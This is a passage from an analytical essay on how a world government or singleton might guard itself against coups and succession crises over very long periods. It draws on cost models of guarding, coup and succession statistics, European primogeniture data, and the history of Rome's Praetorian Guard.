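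Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* explains the idea with Sagan's example of aircraft engines. Suppose an aircraft can fly on any one engine, and each engine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given flight. Each also has a 1 in 10 million chance of catching fire and destroying the aircraft. With one engine, the chance of a crash is about 1 in 1,000. With two it is about 1 in 830,000, and with three about 1 in 3.3 million. A fourth engine raises the chance again, to 1 in 2.5 million, because the extra risk of fire now outweighs the extra protection against failure.

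### When the guards are part of the danger

For a ruler, the equivalent of an engine fire is a guard who joins the plot. This is the guardianship dilemma again, and it changes the shape of the cost curve. Let G be guarding as a percentage of output, and suppose the annual hazard is

h0 × e^(−kG) + cG.

The first term is the danger from everyone else, which starts at h0 and shrinks as guarding grows. The second is the danger from the guards, which grows with their number. The total is lowest where one more unit of guarding adds as much danger as it removes:

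G = (1/k) × ln(k × h0 / c).

If c is larger than k × h0, the ruler is safest with no guards at all.

With the same starting hazard of 5 percent and the same tenfold cut for each 1 percent of output spent on guarding, k is about 2.3. If each 1 percent also adds 1 in 100,000 to the annual hazard, the hazard is lowest when guarding takes 4.1 percent of output, at about 1 in 22,000. It would be 1 in 12,500 at 3 percent of output and 1 in 10,000 at 10 percent.

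An annual hazard of 1 in 22,000 gives a 90 percent chance of lasting about 2,300 years and practically no chance of lasting a million. Spending stops at 4.1 percent, even if the ruler is still frightened and has plenty of money left, because more guards would increase the danger. Conquering more territory to pay for them would make matters worse.

Better guards would help more than additional ones. If guards were ten times more trustworthy, the lowest possible hazard would fall to about 1 in 180,000. The best level of guarding would rise to 5.1 percent of output, because the ruler could safely employ more guards. Reaching the million-year target would require guards about 700 times more trustworthy than in the first case. So a ruler who already has the best level of guarding could still spend money on making the guards more trustworthy, such as through better vetting or higher pay. But the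 people who do the vetting are guards too, so they would also need to be vetted.

The straight-line term cG may be too pessimistic. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) replied to Sagan that a larger force can also control its own traitors better, because it has enough people to assign two to every critical task. Guards of Russian nuclear weapons work under a three-person rule. Suppose that 1 guard in 1,000 is a traitor. If any one of 20 guards can cause a disaster alone, the chance that at least one is a traitor is about 1 in 50. If the 20 work in pairs and both members of a pair must be traitors to cause a disaster, the chance of at least one such pair is about 1 in 100,000. This assumes that traitors turn up independently, and much of the benefit disappears if they recruit their partners.

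Bunn also showed that the estimated value of extra guards depends heavily on untested assumptions. In one of Sagan's calculations, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness because people shirk when they expect others to act. At that rate, a force of six is useless. When Bunn instead assumed that each new guard multiplies the others' effectiveness by 0.95, the force became almost 100 percent effective and stayed so as more guards were added. He thought mock attacks on real facilities could help show which assumption was right. A singleton could also stage mock coups, although plotters might learn from them too.

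A ruler who doesn't know the curve can keep adding guards after they have started to reduce security, which is a worse mistake than stopping too early. Ghaffarzadegan simulated a controller who hires more guards whenever security falls short of a target. The number of infiltrators is the size of the force multiplied by the chance of infiltration, and that chance rises when hiring exceeds the capacity to supervise. Security improves at first, then starts to fall before it reaches the target. The controller responds to the shortfall by hiring still more guards, which makes security worse, and only the budget limits the hiring. A singleton that made the same mistake could keep adding guards for as long as it found more resources, becoming less safe as it did so.

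### Spending more on survival as other wants are met

So far the ruler has aimed for a fixed level of safety. Most people instead weigh safety against other things they could buy, and economists have studied how that trade-off changes with wealth.

Hall and Jones, in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007), started from the rise in health care from 5.2 percent of American spending in 1950 to 15.4 percent in 2000. In their basic model, a person's lifetime satisfaction is the number of years lived multiplied by the satisfaction of each year. Money can go on consumption, which improves each year, or on health, which adds years. A third car adds little satisfaction to a year, but an extra year of life adds as much as the one before it. As people get richer, they therefore spend a growing share of their money on staying alive. The model expresses the best split using elasticities,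 where an elasticity is the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 percent. At the optimum, health spending divided by consumption equals the elasticity of life expectancy with respect to health spending, divided by the elasticity of satisfaction with respect to consumption.

For example, suppose a year with consumption c is worth 1 − 1/c, and that spending 10 percent more on survival lengthens survival by about 1 percent. Someone with an income of 2 should then spend 8 percent of it on survival, rising to 35 percent at an income of 10 and 73 percent at 100. Consumption still rises, from 1.8 to 6.5 to 27, but survival spending takes about two-fifths of the rise in income from 2 to 10 and about three-quarters of the rise from 10 to 100.

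Trammell and Aschenbrenner applied similar reasoning to a whole civilisation. Each year, a planner chooses what share x of possible consumption to keep and gives up the rest for safety. The annual hazard is proportional to A^α × x^β, where A is the level of technology. In their simulation α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling technology doubles the hazard, while halving the share consumed cuts it to a quarter. While society is poor, the planner gives up nothing and the hazard rises. As society grows richer, the planner starts spending on safety, and the hazard eventually falls. In the long run of that example, the share consumed shrinks by 1.2 percent a year and safety spending approaches the whole of output, but consumption still grows by 0.8 percent a year because output grows by 2 percent. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls the same shift towards safety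 spending a "pivot to safety".

If a ruler behaved like this, guarding would grow forever, both in total and as a share of output. But if extra consumption loses its value too slowly, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner accepts a constant positive hazard, which is eventually fatal. A ruler who always wants much more might therefore accept more danger than one who is easily satisfied. This assumes that the ruler discounts the future to some degree. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that if such a ruler didn't, it would care greatly about stability, because most of the resources it could ever use lie in the far future.

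These models may fit a ruler poorly in other ways. In Hall and Jones's model, death ends all satisfaction. A dictator may expect losing power to be about as bad, but an official of a world republic who loses an election returns to ordinary life, so he has much less reason to spend on keeping office. A dictator also differs from a planner who cares about everyone, because he can make his subjects consume less for the sake of his own safety. He might spend far more on guarding than the models suggest, and start while the world was still poor.

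The models also assume that more spending keeps improving the chance of survival. Hall and Jones describe a race between the falling value of consumption and the falling returns to health spending. If it were technologically impossible to live beyond 100, they say, health spending would stop rising at that point. Spending on guards would likewise stop rising if the hazard could not fall below some floor, or if the guards were untrustworthy. In the example where the guards are a danger, a ruler might spend closer to 4.1 percent of output on guarding as it got richer, but would never choose to spend more than that.

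One objection to the existential-risk model is weaker for a world power without rivals. A reply in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argued that rich states, however much they consume, may still spend on dangerous weapons because they fear conquest. A world power has no conqueror to fear, so wealth could more easily make it cautious. But its provinces or ministries might still race to arm against each other if the ruler let them.

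In their 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue against simply stopping growth. If dangerous technology already exists, standing still leaves that danger in place, and the growth rate that minimises total risk is usually above zero. Growth in their model comes from better technology, so the argument does not favour endless accumulation. A singleton could stop expanding its territory and keep improving its methods of guarding.

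### Buying safety in stages

A ruler could secure a million years of safety in stages. William MacAskill's essay on path-dependence for Forethought describes a world government that can very probably stay in power for 10 years. It uses that time to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". On this account, the point of no return could come long before anyone has the technology for permanent rule.

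How well this works depends on what "very probably" means. Suppose each period is twice as long as the last, and the government has a 90 percent chance of surviving each one. It needs 17 periods to pass a million years, and its chance of surviving all of them is only 17 percent. Its annual risk halves with each period, but its risk over the whole period stays the same, so it eventually falls. If the risk per period also halves, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the chance of lasting forever is about 81 percent. To have a chance of lasting forever, the government therefore needs each period to be safer than the last as well as longer.

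Guarding a very long rule may not take much output. Suppose the hazard is 1 in 950 in year 100 and then falls with the square of time. The chance of lasting forever after year 100 is then 90 percent. If each 1 percent of output devoted to guarding still cuts the hazard tenfold, guarding takes 1.7 percent of output in year 100 and 9.7 percent in year one million. A singleton of fixed size would have to keep increasing this share, but guarding would not absorb all of its output for about 10^51 years, so it has no practical need to expand.

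*AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, makes a similar case for stability in stages and adds that much of the cost may be fixed, such as restructuring governments so that they can continuously vet essential AI systems. Once a society has paid this for a few decades of safety, it might extend that period by several orders of magnitude at little extra cost. If the fixed part were 3 percent of output and each further tenfold cut in the hazard took only 0.1 percent, safety for a century would take about 3.2 percent of output, and safety for a million years about 3.6 percent.

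They give no figures and allow that other factors might make each further step more expensive. A "fixed" cost can mean two things. Rebuilding a government is mostly a one-off cost, after which guarding could nearly end. Central enforcement, another of their examples, has to continue every year, so its cost would recur even if it never rose. In both cases, their argument favours a ruler who builds the system early and then has little to add.

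### Impatient rulers and stronger challengers

How much more a ruler with plans for a million years should spend on guarding than one who cares only about its own lifetime depends on how quickly spending reduces the hazard. Suppose a ruler values whatever output remains after guarding and discounts the future at 2 percent a year. If each 1 percent of output spent on guarding cuts the hazard tenfold, this ruler should spend about 2.7 percent, while one who discounts at only one part in a million a year should spend 7 percent. If doubling the spending only halves the hazard, the impatient ruler should spend about 3 percent and the patient one 49 percent. Even then, the patient ruler would face a hazard of about 1 in 28,000 a year.

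Forethought's essay argues that if technology let people live indefinitely, self-interest would give those in power more reason to entrench themselves, since they would enjoy the benefits for longer.

Faster change would have a similar effect on rulers who remained mortal. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that if AI sped up social and technological change, a single year could bring a great deal of turmoil. If events came a hundred times faster, a ruler who wanted 50 more years in power would have to survive 5,000 years' worth of them. On the tenfold curve, guarding against them would take 3.4 percent of output, twice as much as an ordinary century requires.

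All these calculations assume that the challengers stay as they are. If they learn, and the hazard without guarding grows tenfold every century, then on the tenfold curve the ruler must spend another 1 percent of output each century to stay equally safe, and guarding would use up all output within 10,000 years. If the guards' methods improve just as fast, the same share of output is enough indefinitely. As Bunn says of nuclear sites, a force that is highly effective against three well-trained attackers may be grossly insufficient against ten. So American regulators first decide how strong an attack a facility must withstand, and then judge whether its guards could defeat it.

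In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, whether growth can make a society safer depends on the same comparison. If a society keeps its consumption fixed and puts all further growth into safety, the hazard falls only when β is greater than α. With α at 1 and β at 2, doubling output in this way halves the hazard. If the two were equal, doubling output would leave the hazard unchanged, and however much a ruler's economy grew, the hazard would fall only if consumption kept falling.

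A singleton may be able to stop its challengers from improving. If it reached technological maturity, the point at which all major technologies have been invented, plotters would have no new weapons to discover. It could also halt research earlier and forbid anyone to resume it. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that a singleton that did this too soon might not develop the means to leave Earth before the planet becomes uninhabitable.

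## Statistics on coups and successions

The calculations above assumed a hazard of 5 percent a year for a world power that did nothing to protect itself. Nobody has data on such a power, but political scientists have recorded how rulers with ordinary guards left office and how long their regimes lasted.

The best-known count, Svolik's, covers 303 authoritarian rulers who lost power between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them, or 68 percent. Popular uprisings removed 32, another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise, assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16.

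The finding that insiders removed two in three dictators covers only the 303 who left by unconstitutional means. It excludes those who died of natural causes, lost an election or retired at the end of a term. *Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell, 2014) cites Svolik's finding that most exits in those years were unconstitutional. There must then have been fewer than 606 exits in total, so insiders removed somewhere between a third and two-thirds of all the dictators who left office. The true figure is probably near the bottom of that range, since *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival*, a chapter of a thesis on coups, cites an estimate that coups account for about a third of exits.

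"Coup" is also a slightly misleading word for all 205 removals, and "removed by insiders" describes them better. Svolik's category covers leaders removed by members of the government, the military or the security forces. In some cases soldiers stormed a palace. In others a junta dropped its own chairman, as Argentina's did with Roberto Viola in 1981, and that is closer to factional defection.

Coups have become rarer. Powell and Thyne (2011) counted 227 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, or nearly four a year. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, another chapter of the same thesis, gives a total of 245 from their data through 2024. That leaves about 18 from 2011 to 2024, or a little over one a year, though revisions to older entries may account for some of the difference. The number of dictatorships has also fallen, but much less, from an average of about 70 between 1946 and 2010 to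 55 in 2016. The share of dictators who fall to coups has therefore probably dropped since Svolik's count, but these totals can't be used to calculate the new share because they also include coups against elected governments.

### Rulers fall more often than regimes

When Islamic extremists assassinated Anwar Sadat in 1981, Hosni Mubarak, a member of his inner circle, took over and Egypt's regime carried on. In Iran, protests drove out the Shah in 1979 and clerics replaced the entire ruling elite. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, distinguish a change of leader, as in Egypt, from a change of regime, as in Iran. They define a regime by its formal and informal rules about which group leaders can come from and who influences policy. Their data cover 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, in countries with more than a million people.

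Only about 45 percent of leadership changes also ended the regime. Rulers lasted about seven years on average before someone ousted them, and regimes lasted about twice as long. The gap varied by type of regime. In monarchies, domestic opponents ousted about 5 percent of rulers each year, but only about 2 percent of regimes ended. Under military rule, the figures were 16 to 20 percent for rulers and 13 percent for regimes. In personalist dictatorships, where one person controls policy and appointments, ruler and regime usually fell together.

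For a singleton, the regime usually matters more than its leader, because the agency at the top can outlast whoever heads it. If one party ran the world and replaced its chairman with another member, the singleton would survive. It would fall if a different group seized power and pursued other goals, even if the world stayed united under that group. The exception is a singleton that consists of one person's will, which ends when that ruler is lost.

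The 280 regimes ruled for a total of 4,587 years, which gives a hazard of about 6 percent a year. This is slightly too high because some were still in power in 2010. The average for these regimes, which had guards, was therefore close to the 5 percent that the earlier calculations assumed without guards. Even monarchies, with a hazard of 2 percent a year, would have only a 13 percent chance of lasting a century. A 90 percent chance would require a hazard about one-twentieth of that.

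Rulers, however, decide how much to spend on protection, and they have reason to fear their own fall even when the regime would survive it. Geddes and her colleagues found that 69 percent of ousted personalist dictators were exiled, imprisoned or killed soon afterwards, compared with 37 percent of leaders of dominant-party regimes. The ruler's fate also depends on what replaces the regime. When a party dictatorship gave way to democracy, its last leader had an 80 percent chance of escaping all three, but only a 36 percent chance when a new dictatorship took over. For personalist dictators, the chances were 36 percent and 16 percent.

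A singleton's ruler couldn't go into exile, which is one of the milder punishments for losing power. This could lead the ruler to spend far more on guarding than the singleton itself needed. Making the loss of power less terrible might be a cheap way to reduce that spending, but it's unclear whether anyone could guarantee a former world dictator's safety, since the successor would control the courts and the police.

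How a ruler came to power also matters. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* reports that just over half of the leaders who took office irregularly between 1945 and 2015 also left irregularly (158 of 308), compared with 14.5 percent of those who took office by regular means. Much of this gap must reflect the difference between unstable dictatorships and settled democracies. Still, the first ruler of a singleton founded by a seizure of power would belong to the group that more often left irregularly.

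### What rival security forces achieve

Many rulers guard against coups by creating forces outside the army's command, such as a presidential guard, a militarised police force or a militia. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018) examines it using data on security forces across countries and over time, and 16 case studies. De Bruin's later book, *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, draws on data from 110 countries over fifty years.

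She found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed when rulers had rival forces, mainly because some soldiers then had an incentive to resist the coup. Rival forces did little to stop plotters from coordinating. According to a summary of the article by Hamilton College, where she taught, rulers with rival forces did not face fewer coup attempts. In the book, she argues that a new force can provoke coups by causing resentment in the regular army, and that armed resistance to a coup can turn it into a civil war.

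These effects can cancel out because the hazard from coups is the rate of attempts multiplied by their chance of success. If a ruler faces one attempt every 20 years and half of them succeed, the hazard is 2.5 percent a year. A rival force that halves the chance of success cuts the hazard to 1.25 percent. But if the army is angry enough to try every 12 years, the hazard rises to 2.1 percent and most of the benefit is lost. A reviewer of the book for PRIO, the Peace Research Institute Oslo, was unimpressed by counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups and thought De Bruin's results fit that view.

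Civil war is an especially important risk for a singleton because a long war between the army and the presidential guard could leave two agencies at the top. A successful coup replaces the people in charge but may still leave only one. A ruler who sets armed forces against each other may therefore gain personal safety but make the singleton more likely to break up.

Counterbalancing divides an army, which tends to make it worse at fighting foreign enemies. A singleton has no foreign enemies, so it would largely avoid this drawback, and its rulers might divide their army more than any past ruler dared to.

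### Why an heir is both useful and dangerous

A ruler who grows old without naming a successor gives allies reason to worry. Their income and perhaps their lives depend on the regime, and they expect a struggle when the ruler dies. They may back a contender early or decide that staging a coup themselves is safer. A named heir reassures them that someone will keep rewarding their loyalty.

But an heir also has a motive to remove the ruler and growing means to do so. The political scientist John Herz named this the "crown-prince problem" in 1952. According to *Last step to the throne*, a game-theoretic study of rulers and their successors, letting an heir build up power can make the succession smoother, but the heir may not wait for the ruler to die.

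The economist Gordon Tullock argued in *Autocracy* (1987) that the best heir is someone much younger, such as a son, who can wait for the throne and still have a long reign. Suppose that everyone lives to 70, the ruler is 50, and a coup has an even chance of success. A brother of 45 would get 5 years on the throne by waiting, while a coup would give him an even chance of 25 years, or 12.5 on average, so he does better by rebelling. A son of 25 would get 25 years by waiting, while a coup would give him an even chance of 45, or 22.5 on average, so he does better by waiting, even if he feels no affection for his father.

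European monarchies provide a test, because they used different rules of succession for centuries. Kokkonen and Sundell collected data on 961 monarchs in 42 states between 1000 and 1800. Under primogeniture, the eldest son inherited. Under agnatic seniority, the throne usually went to the ruler's next brother. In elective monarchies, the elite chose a king, normally from the royal family. Kokkonen and Sundell counted a monarch as deposed if domestic enemies murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war. The last column of the table is a rough rate calculated from their averages.

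| Rule of succession | Monarchs | Average age gap to successor (years) | Average reign (years) | Percent deposed | Depositions per 100 years of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primogeniture | 451 | 22 | 21.6 | 16 | 0.7 |
| Election | 386 | 15 | 12.4 | 49 | 4.0 |
| Agnatic seniority | 124 | 10 | 9.1 | 57 | 6.3 |

Kings became safer for other reasons during these centuries, so a simple comparison may exaggerate the effect of primogeniture. Kokkonen and Sundell therefore used a Cox model, which estimates how different factors multiply the hazard at each point in a reign. After they allowed for parliaments, religion, foreign threats, the age of the state and changes over time, the hazard was still 63 percent lower under primogeniture than under election. Comparing periods within the same state gave about the same figure.

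The results also suggest that a king was safer with no heir than with a dangerous one. Kings under agnatic seniority, who had a clear heir of nearly their own age, were more likely to lose the throne than elected kings, who had no crown prince to fear but left their allies uncertain about the future.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Kings succeeded by brothers were four to six times as likely to have been deposed as kings succeeded by sons, but rebels who overthrow a king seldom crown his son, so the deposition may explain who succeeded him. Kokkonen and Sundell also counted a new succession law only if it produced at least one orderly succession and the new monarch survived the first year, so their data omit laws that failed at their first use. This could make primogeniture look better than it was, since most reforming states adopted it.

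The hazard of domestic deposition was also about 30 to 50 percent higher for each additional monarch whom foreigners deposed in a state during a century. States that often lost kings to foreigners may simply have been weak, and Kokkonen and Sundell say their measure can't separate the size of a threat from a state's ability to cope with it. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict McMahon and Slantchev's argument that a large outside threat keeps generals loyal, and it's unclear whether having no neighbours would make a world monarch safer.

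Primogeniture could put a child or a fool on the throne, and states that adopted it were at first more likely to lose their kings to foreign enemies. A world monarchy would have no foreign enemies to fear. Even for states that did, the stability primogeniture brought outweighed this drawback after two or three centuries. All 11 states that kept election or agnatic seniority throughout their existence eventually lost their independence, most of them to invaders. Competition between states removed bad rules of succession from Europe, but a world power without rivals could keep a bad rule for as long as it survived its own succession crises.

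*Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe* (Opalo, 2020) describes another study by Kokkonen and Sundell, covering civil wars in 28 states over 800 years. They looked at monarchs who died naturally, because the timing of a natural death doesn't normally depend on how unstable the country is. They found that successions substantially raised the risk of civil war, but less so under primogeniture. A later book by the same researchers and Jørgen Møller, which Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* summarises, reports fewer succession wars and longer-lived dynasties under primogeniture in a sample of 27 monarchies.

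### Heirs and rules in modern dictatorships

Many modern dictators accept formal rules of succession, but most resist naming a successor, for fear of strengthening a rival. *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies* (Brownlee, 2007) examined 258 rulers who were not monarchs and had held power for at least three years, and found 22 cases where a son might have taken over. Brownlee explains the outcomes by whether the ruling party is older than the ruler. An established party already has a way of choosing leaders, so its members don't need a dynasty to avoid a fight. Rulers installed their sons in only 3 of the 15 cases where the party came first. In the other 7 cases, 5 rulers groomed a son, and all 5 sons took office.

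These results fit Tullock's account, since allies accepted a son when they had no other way to agree on a leader. But they are weak evidence on whether grooming a son makes a ruler safer. Brownlee excludes Nicolae Ceaușescu and Saddam Hussein, who both had sons lined up to succeed them, because they fell for reasons unrelated to succession. That is reasonable for studying whom elites accept, but a test of whether an heir protects a ruler should include them.

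Frantz and Stein (2017), in *Countering Coups*, looked at succession rules instead of families and found that dictators with institutionalised rules faced fewer coup attempts. Their explanation is that people with a good chance of inheriting power have more to gain by waiting than by plotting. Without them, a plot is harder to organise. This would make succession rules unusually valuable, because De Bruin found that rival forces did not reduce the number of attempts.

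The political scientist Sharman argues that cause and effect run the other way, and that autocrats name successors once the threat of a coup is already low, because only then is it safe to give someone that much power. If so, a frightened ruler who copied the practice might create a rival just when the threat of a coup was high. The European evidence weakens this objection a little, since primogeniture went with fewer depositions even within the same state, but kings may also have introduced it when they were strong.

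### What happens when the ruler dies

When Uzbekistan's president, Islam Karimov, died in September 2016, the constitution said that the chairman of the Senate should take over. The elite instead gave power to the prime minister, and there was no visible crisis. In *When Dictators Die* (2016), Kendall-Taylor and Frantz studied all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012 and found that the absence of a crisis was typical.

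Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?* reports that after a ruler died, the regime was still in power the following year in 87 percent of cases and five years later in 76 percent. After other kinds of exit, only 43 percent of regimes survived to the following year and 32 percent for five years. Coups occurred in 6 percent of the years when a ruler died, compared with 32 percent of the years when a ruler left in some other way.

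These comparisons make a ruler's death in office look safer than it is. The other kinds of exit include coups and revolts, so they involve more coups and collapsed regimes. For a singleton deciding how much to worry about succession, a better comparison is with years when no ruler dies. About 13 percent of regimes were gone by the year after the ruler's death, but in the next four years the survivors fell at a rate of only about 3 percent a year. So death in office seems to bring a brief period of much greater danger.

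The danger depends heavily on the type of regime. Highly personalised dictatorships collapsed after a leader's death in 22 percent of cases, and those with strong parties or other institutions in 6 percent. If a singleton's rulers each reigned for 16 years, the average for dictators who died in office, it would go through six successions in a century. With no other threats, it would have about a 69 percent chance of surviving all six at the lower risk and about a 23 percent chance at the higher one. It would face the same danger in the next century, so it would always need the allies and institutions that manage succession.

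The 79 dictators were also an unusual group, because by the time they died they had usually defeated their enemies and surrounded themselves with people who preferred supporting them to challenging them. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz think successions are usually calm because these supporters want to keep their privileges and can do so by agreeing on a new leader. A ruler who died soon after taking over the world might leave behind a much less settled group.

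### If rulers did not age

Technology that stopped ageing would end most natural deaths, and with them most of these successions. In a 2018 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described an attempt to estimate the effect. He took data on political leaders, used a Cox model to find how age changed their chance of losing power, then modelled rulers who didn't age. On average, dictators who didn't age stayed in power only four years longer than the usual 12 or so. The estimate seems to have appeared only in the interview and in discussions of it such as *Against immortality?*, not in a published paper, so others can't check the data or the model.

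The number is plausible. If a ruler had the same chance of losing office every year, an increase in the average reign from 12 to 16 years would mean that ageing had caused a quarter of exits, and the other three-quarters would still happen without ageing.

But an average is a poor guide to the longest reigns, which matter most for a singleton. If 99 dictators out of 100 ruled for 12 years and the other ruled for 412, the average would also be 16. Sandberg himself said that a new dictator, who still has many enemies, has a very high risk of losing power. A researcher interviewed in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023) similarly said that personalist rulers who have held office for 20 years are most likely to leave by dying. These rulers would gain the most from not ageing, but no data can show how likely they would be to lose power in year 200.

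Longer lives would also change how people around the ruler behave. In the example of the brother and the son, the son waits because he will outlive his father. The heir of a ruler who never dies gains nothing by waiting, so even a son would have reason to rebel. The ruler could respond by having no heir, and allies would have less need of one if they no longer expected a succession. A fatal accident would then cause the struggle that heirs are meant to prevent, perhaps after centuries without practice at handing over power.

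According to Nyrup, in *The Case Against Eternal Life*, the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. Better medicine is one possible reason.

### Plots that nobody recorded

The rulers in these statistics were all mortal, depended on human guards and shared the world with other states. Foreign governments sometimes paid for coups and sometimes kept dictators from falling. Geddes and her colleagues attribute part of the rise and decline of party and military dictatorships to American and Soviet support during the Cold War. Without foreign states, there would be neither kind of interference, but nobody can subtract its effects from the totals.

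The data also omit plots that never got started. A ruler whom nobody wants to overthrow and a ruler whose police frighten every plotter into giving up are both recorded as having no coups, though only the second would soon fall without the police. Rulers also tend to spend the most on guarding when they are in the most danger, so guarding can be associated with more coups even when it prevents many. Counts of coups therefore can't show the slope of the cost curves that the earlier calculations relied on.

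The historical record is also too short to establish a very low risk. Even if no regime had fallen in the 4,587 years of rule that Geddes and her colleagues recorded, we could only rule out, with 95 percent confidence, an annual risk of falling above about 1 in 1,500. To have a 90 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years, a singleton would need an annual risk about sixty times lower than that.

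## Historical states that had no equal rival

Every regime in those statistics existed alongside other states. A few older states had no equal within reach, and people have disagreed since antiquity about whether such a state becomes safer or starts to break up.

Rome destroyed Carthage, its last great rival, in 146 BC. The Roman historian Sallust, writing about a century later, dated the Republic's decline from that victory. He argued that fear of Carthage had kept the quarrels between the nobles and the people within limits, and that once the fear had gone, the two sides fought over money and office until the fighting became civil war.

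In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy would become a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy by itself. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) explains that he also worried the despotism would be hard to overthrow, because rebels would have no refuge or help abroad.

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz also argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that the stronger a world government had to be to keep its members in order, the more each of them would gain by controlling it. He therefore expected the prospect of a world government to lead states to prepare for a world civil war. McMahon and Slantchev's equations similarly imply that a ruler's guards are more dangerous when the prize for seizing power is richer.

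*The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025) describes another source of conflict, which the theorist Alexander Wendt calls the struggle for recognition. People want others to accept them as equals, and they sometimes give up their own security for it. Wendt thinks this struggle will eventually produce a world state that recognises everyone. By the same reasoning, a world state that treated some peoples as inferior would face resistance for as long as it did so, and suppressing that resistance could take considerable resources.

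### Why a world state might be safer

Bryan Caplan argues the opposite in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), based on how the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century ended. Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war. Hitler had no serious opposition at home, and Caplan thinks a less aggressive foreign policy would have let him rule for life. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their systems changed because their successors no longer wanted to run them the same way. Poverty didn't force the change, since Communist rule was very secure while millions starved, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good.

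Caplan thinks the successors lost faith mainly because they could see other countries. Senior officials were the most likely to travel, and they found that foreigners were richer and happier. A regime could shield its future leaders by cutting off contact, as North Korea and Communist Albania did. But it would then fall behind its neighbours, until one of them could remove it at little risk. A world state could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even make it more stable, because officials can apply a rule against all change more easily than a rule against changes that endanger the regime.

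If this is right, a world state would need less guarding than earlier dictatorships, or at least a different kind. Caplan thinks better surveillance of the public would add little, because the Soviet Union after Stalin kept its people afraid by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. The dangerous people were hidden sceptics inside the party who might one day lead it. Without foreign countries to admire, fewer officials would become sceptics. But a world state would have to work hard to prevent secession, because a single free and prosperous province could give everyone else something to compare their lives with.

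Caplan gives a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. His estimate rises to 25 percent if the number of countries falls to one, and drops to 0.1 percent if the number doesn't fall at all. He admits that these are guesses, and that the collapse of the Soviet bloc counts as only about one observation.

His explanation also leaves out a domestic reason for reform. Stalin killed many senior officials, so the survivors had good reason to want a milder system whatever life was like abroad. Officials in a world state could have the same reason after a murderous ruler died.

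The political scientist Daniel Deudney expects a world government to be safer in a different sense, according to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*. He argues that states use foreign threats to justify heavy taxes, conscription and the suppression of dissent, and that a world government would have no such excuse. It would also save on defence, for which Jebari and Adler cite global spending of 2.4 trillion dollars in 2023. But foreign enemies can help a regime too. Caplan quotes George Orwell's suggestion in *1984* that hostile totalitarian states prop one another up by keeping their people's fervour alive.

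A state that has defeated its rivals should need to spend more on guarding itself if Sallust and Waltz are right, but less if Caplan and Deudney are. Imperial Rome, Tokugawa Japan and Qing China each went long periods without an equal nearby. Enough evidence survives from each to compare the threats that remained, how the rulers guarded against them, what that cost, and how the order ended.

### Rome, where the guards chose emperors

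Sallust's account matches the general course of the late Republic better than its timing. The first full-scale civil war began in 88 BC, almost sixty years after Carthage fell, and in the meantime the Romans had feared a Germanic invasion of Italy.

After Octavian, soon to be called Augustus, defeated Mark Antony at Actium in 31 BC, no single rival remained to challenge him. But he still faced senators who disliked one-man rule, the memory of the many people he had executed, and widespread banditry after his armies went home. *The Role and Character of the Praetorian Guard and the Praetorian Prefecture* (Kerr, 1991) describes how Augustus turned his wartime bodyguard into an internal security force. The guards at his palace wore civilian dress, with swords under their togas, to avoid offending the Senate.

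The Praetorian Guard probably began with nine cohorts of 500 men. Inscriptions show twelve cohorts by Nero's reign, and in the civil war of AD 69 the emperor Vitellius raised sixteen cohorts of 1,000. Historians dispute the size of the early cohorts, but even if each had 1,000 men, the guard had grown by more than three-quarters in a century. Vespasian, who won the war, cut the guard back to nine cohorts.

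The price of the guards' loyalty rose faster than their numbers. In AD 41 some of them killed the emperor Caligula. The guard took his uncle Claudius to its barracks, where he promised each man 15,000 sesterces. *The Imperial finances* (2008) gives an ordinary legionary's pay as 900 sesterces a year, so the gift was worth almost 17 years' pay. If there were 4,500 guards, the total was 67.5 million sesterces, a year's pay for 75,000 legionaries. From then on, a new emperor needed the guard's approval. When Galba refused to pay a bonus that someone else had promised in his name, the guard replaced him with Otho.

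Kerr nevertheless thinks that a few such episodes have given the guard an unfair reputation. It was loyal for most of its first century and helped to crush major conspiracies in 48 and 65. Even in 41, when guards killed the emperor, the guard helped to preserve the regime. An emperor's bodyguard had little reason to want the Republic restored, so the guards made sure that there was another emperor.

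Being emperor remained extremely dangerous. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* (Ramos, Costa and colleagues, 2021) reports that 43 of the 69 rulers from Augustus to Theodosius, who died in 395, died violently, by murder, by suicide or in battle. That is about ten violent deaths a century. By comparison, domestic enemies deposed about six kings per century of rule under the most dangerous of the European succession rules, although the Roman figure also includes emperors who fell to foreign enemies.

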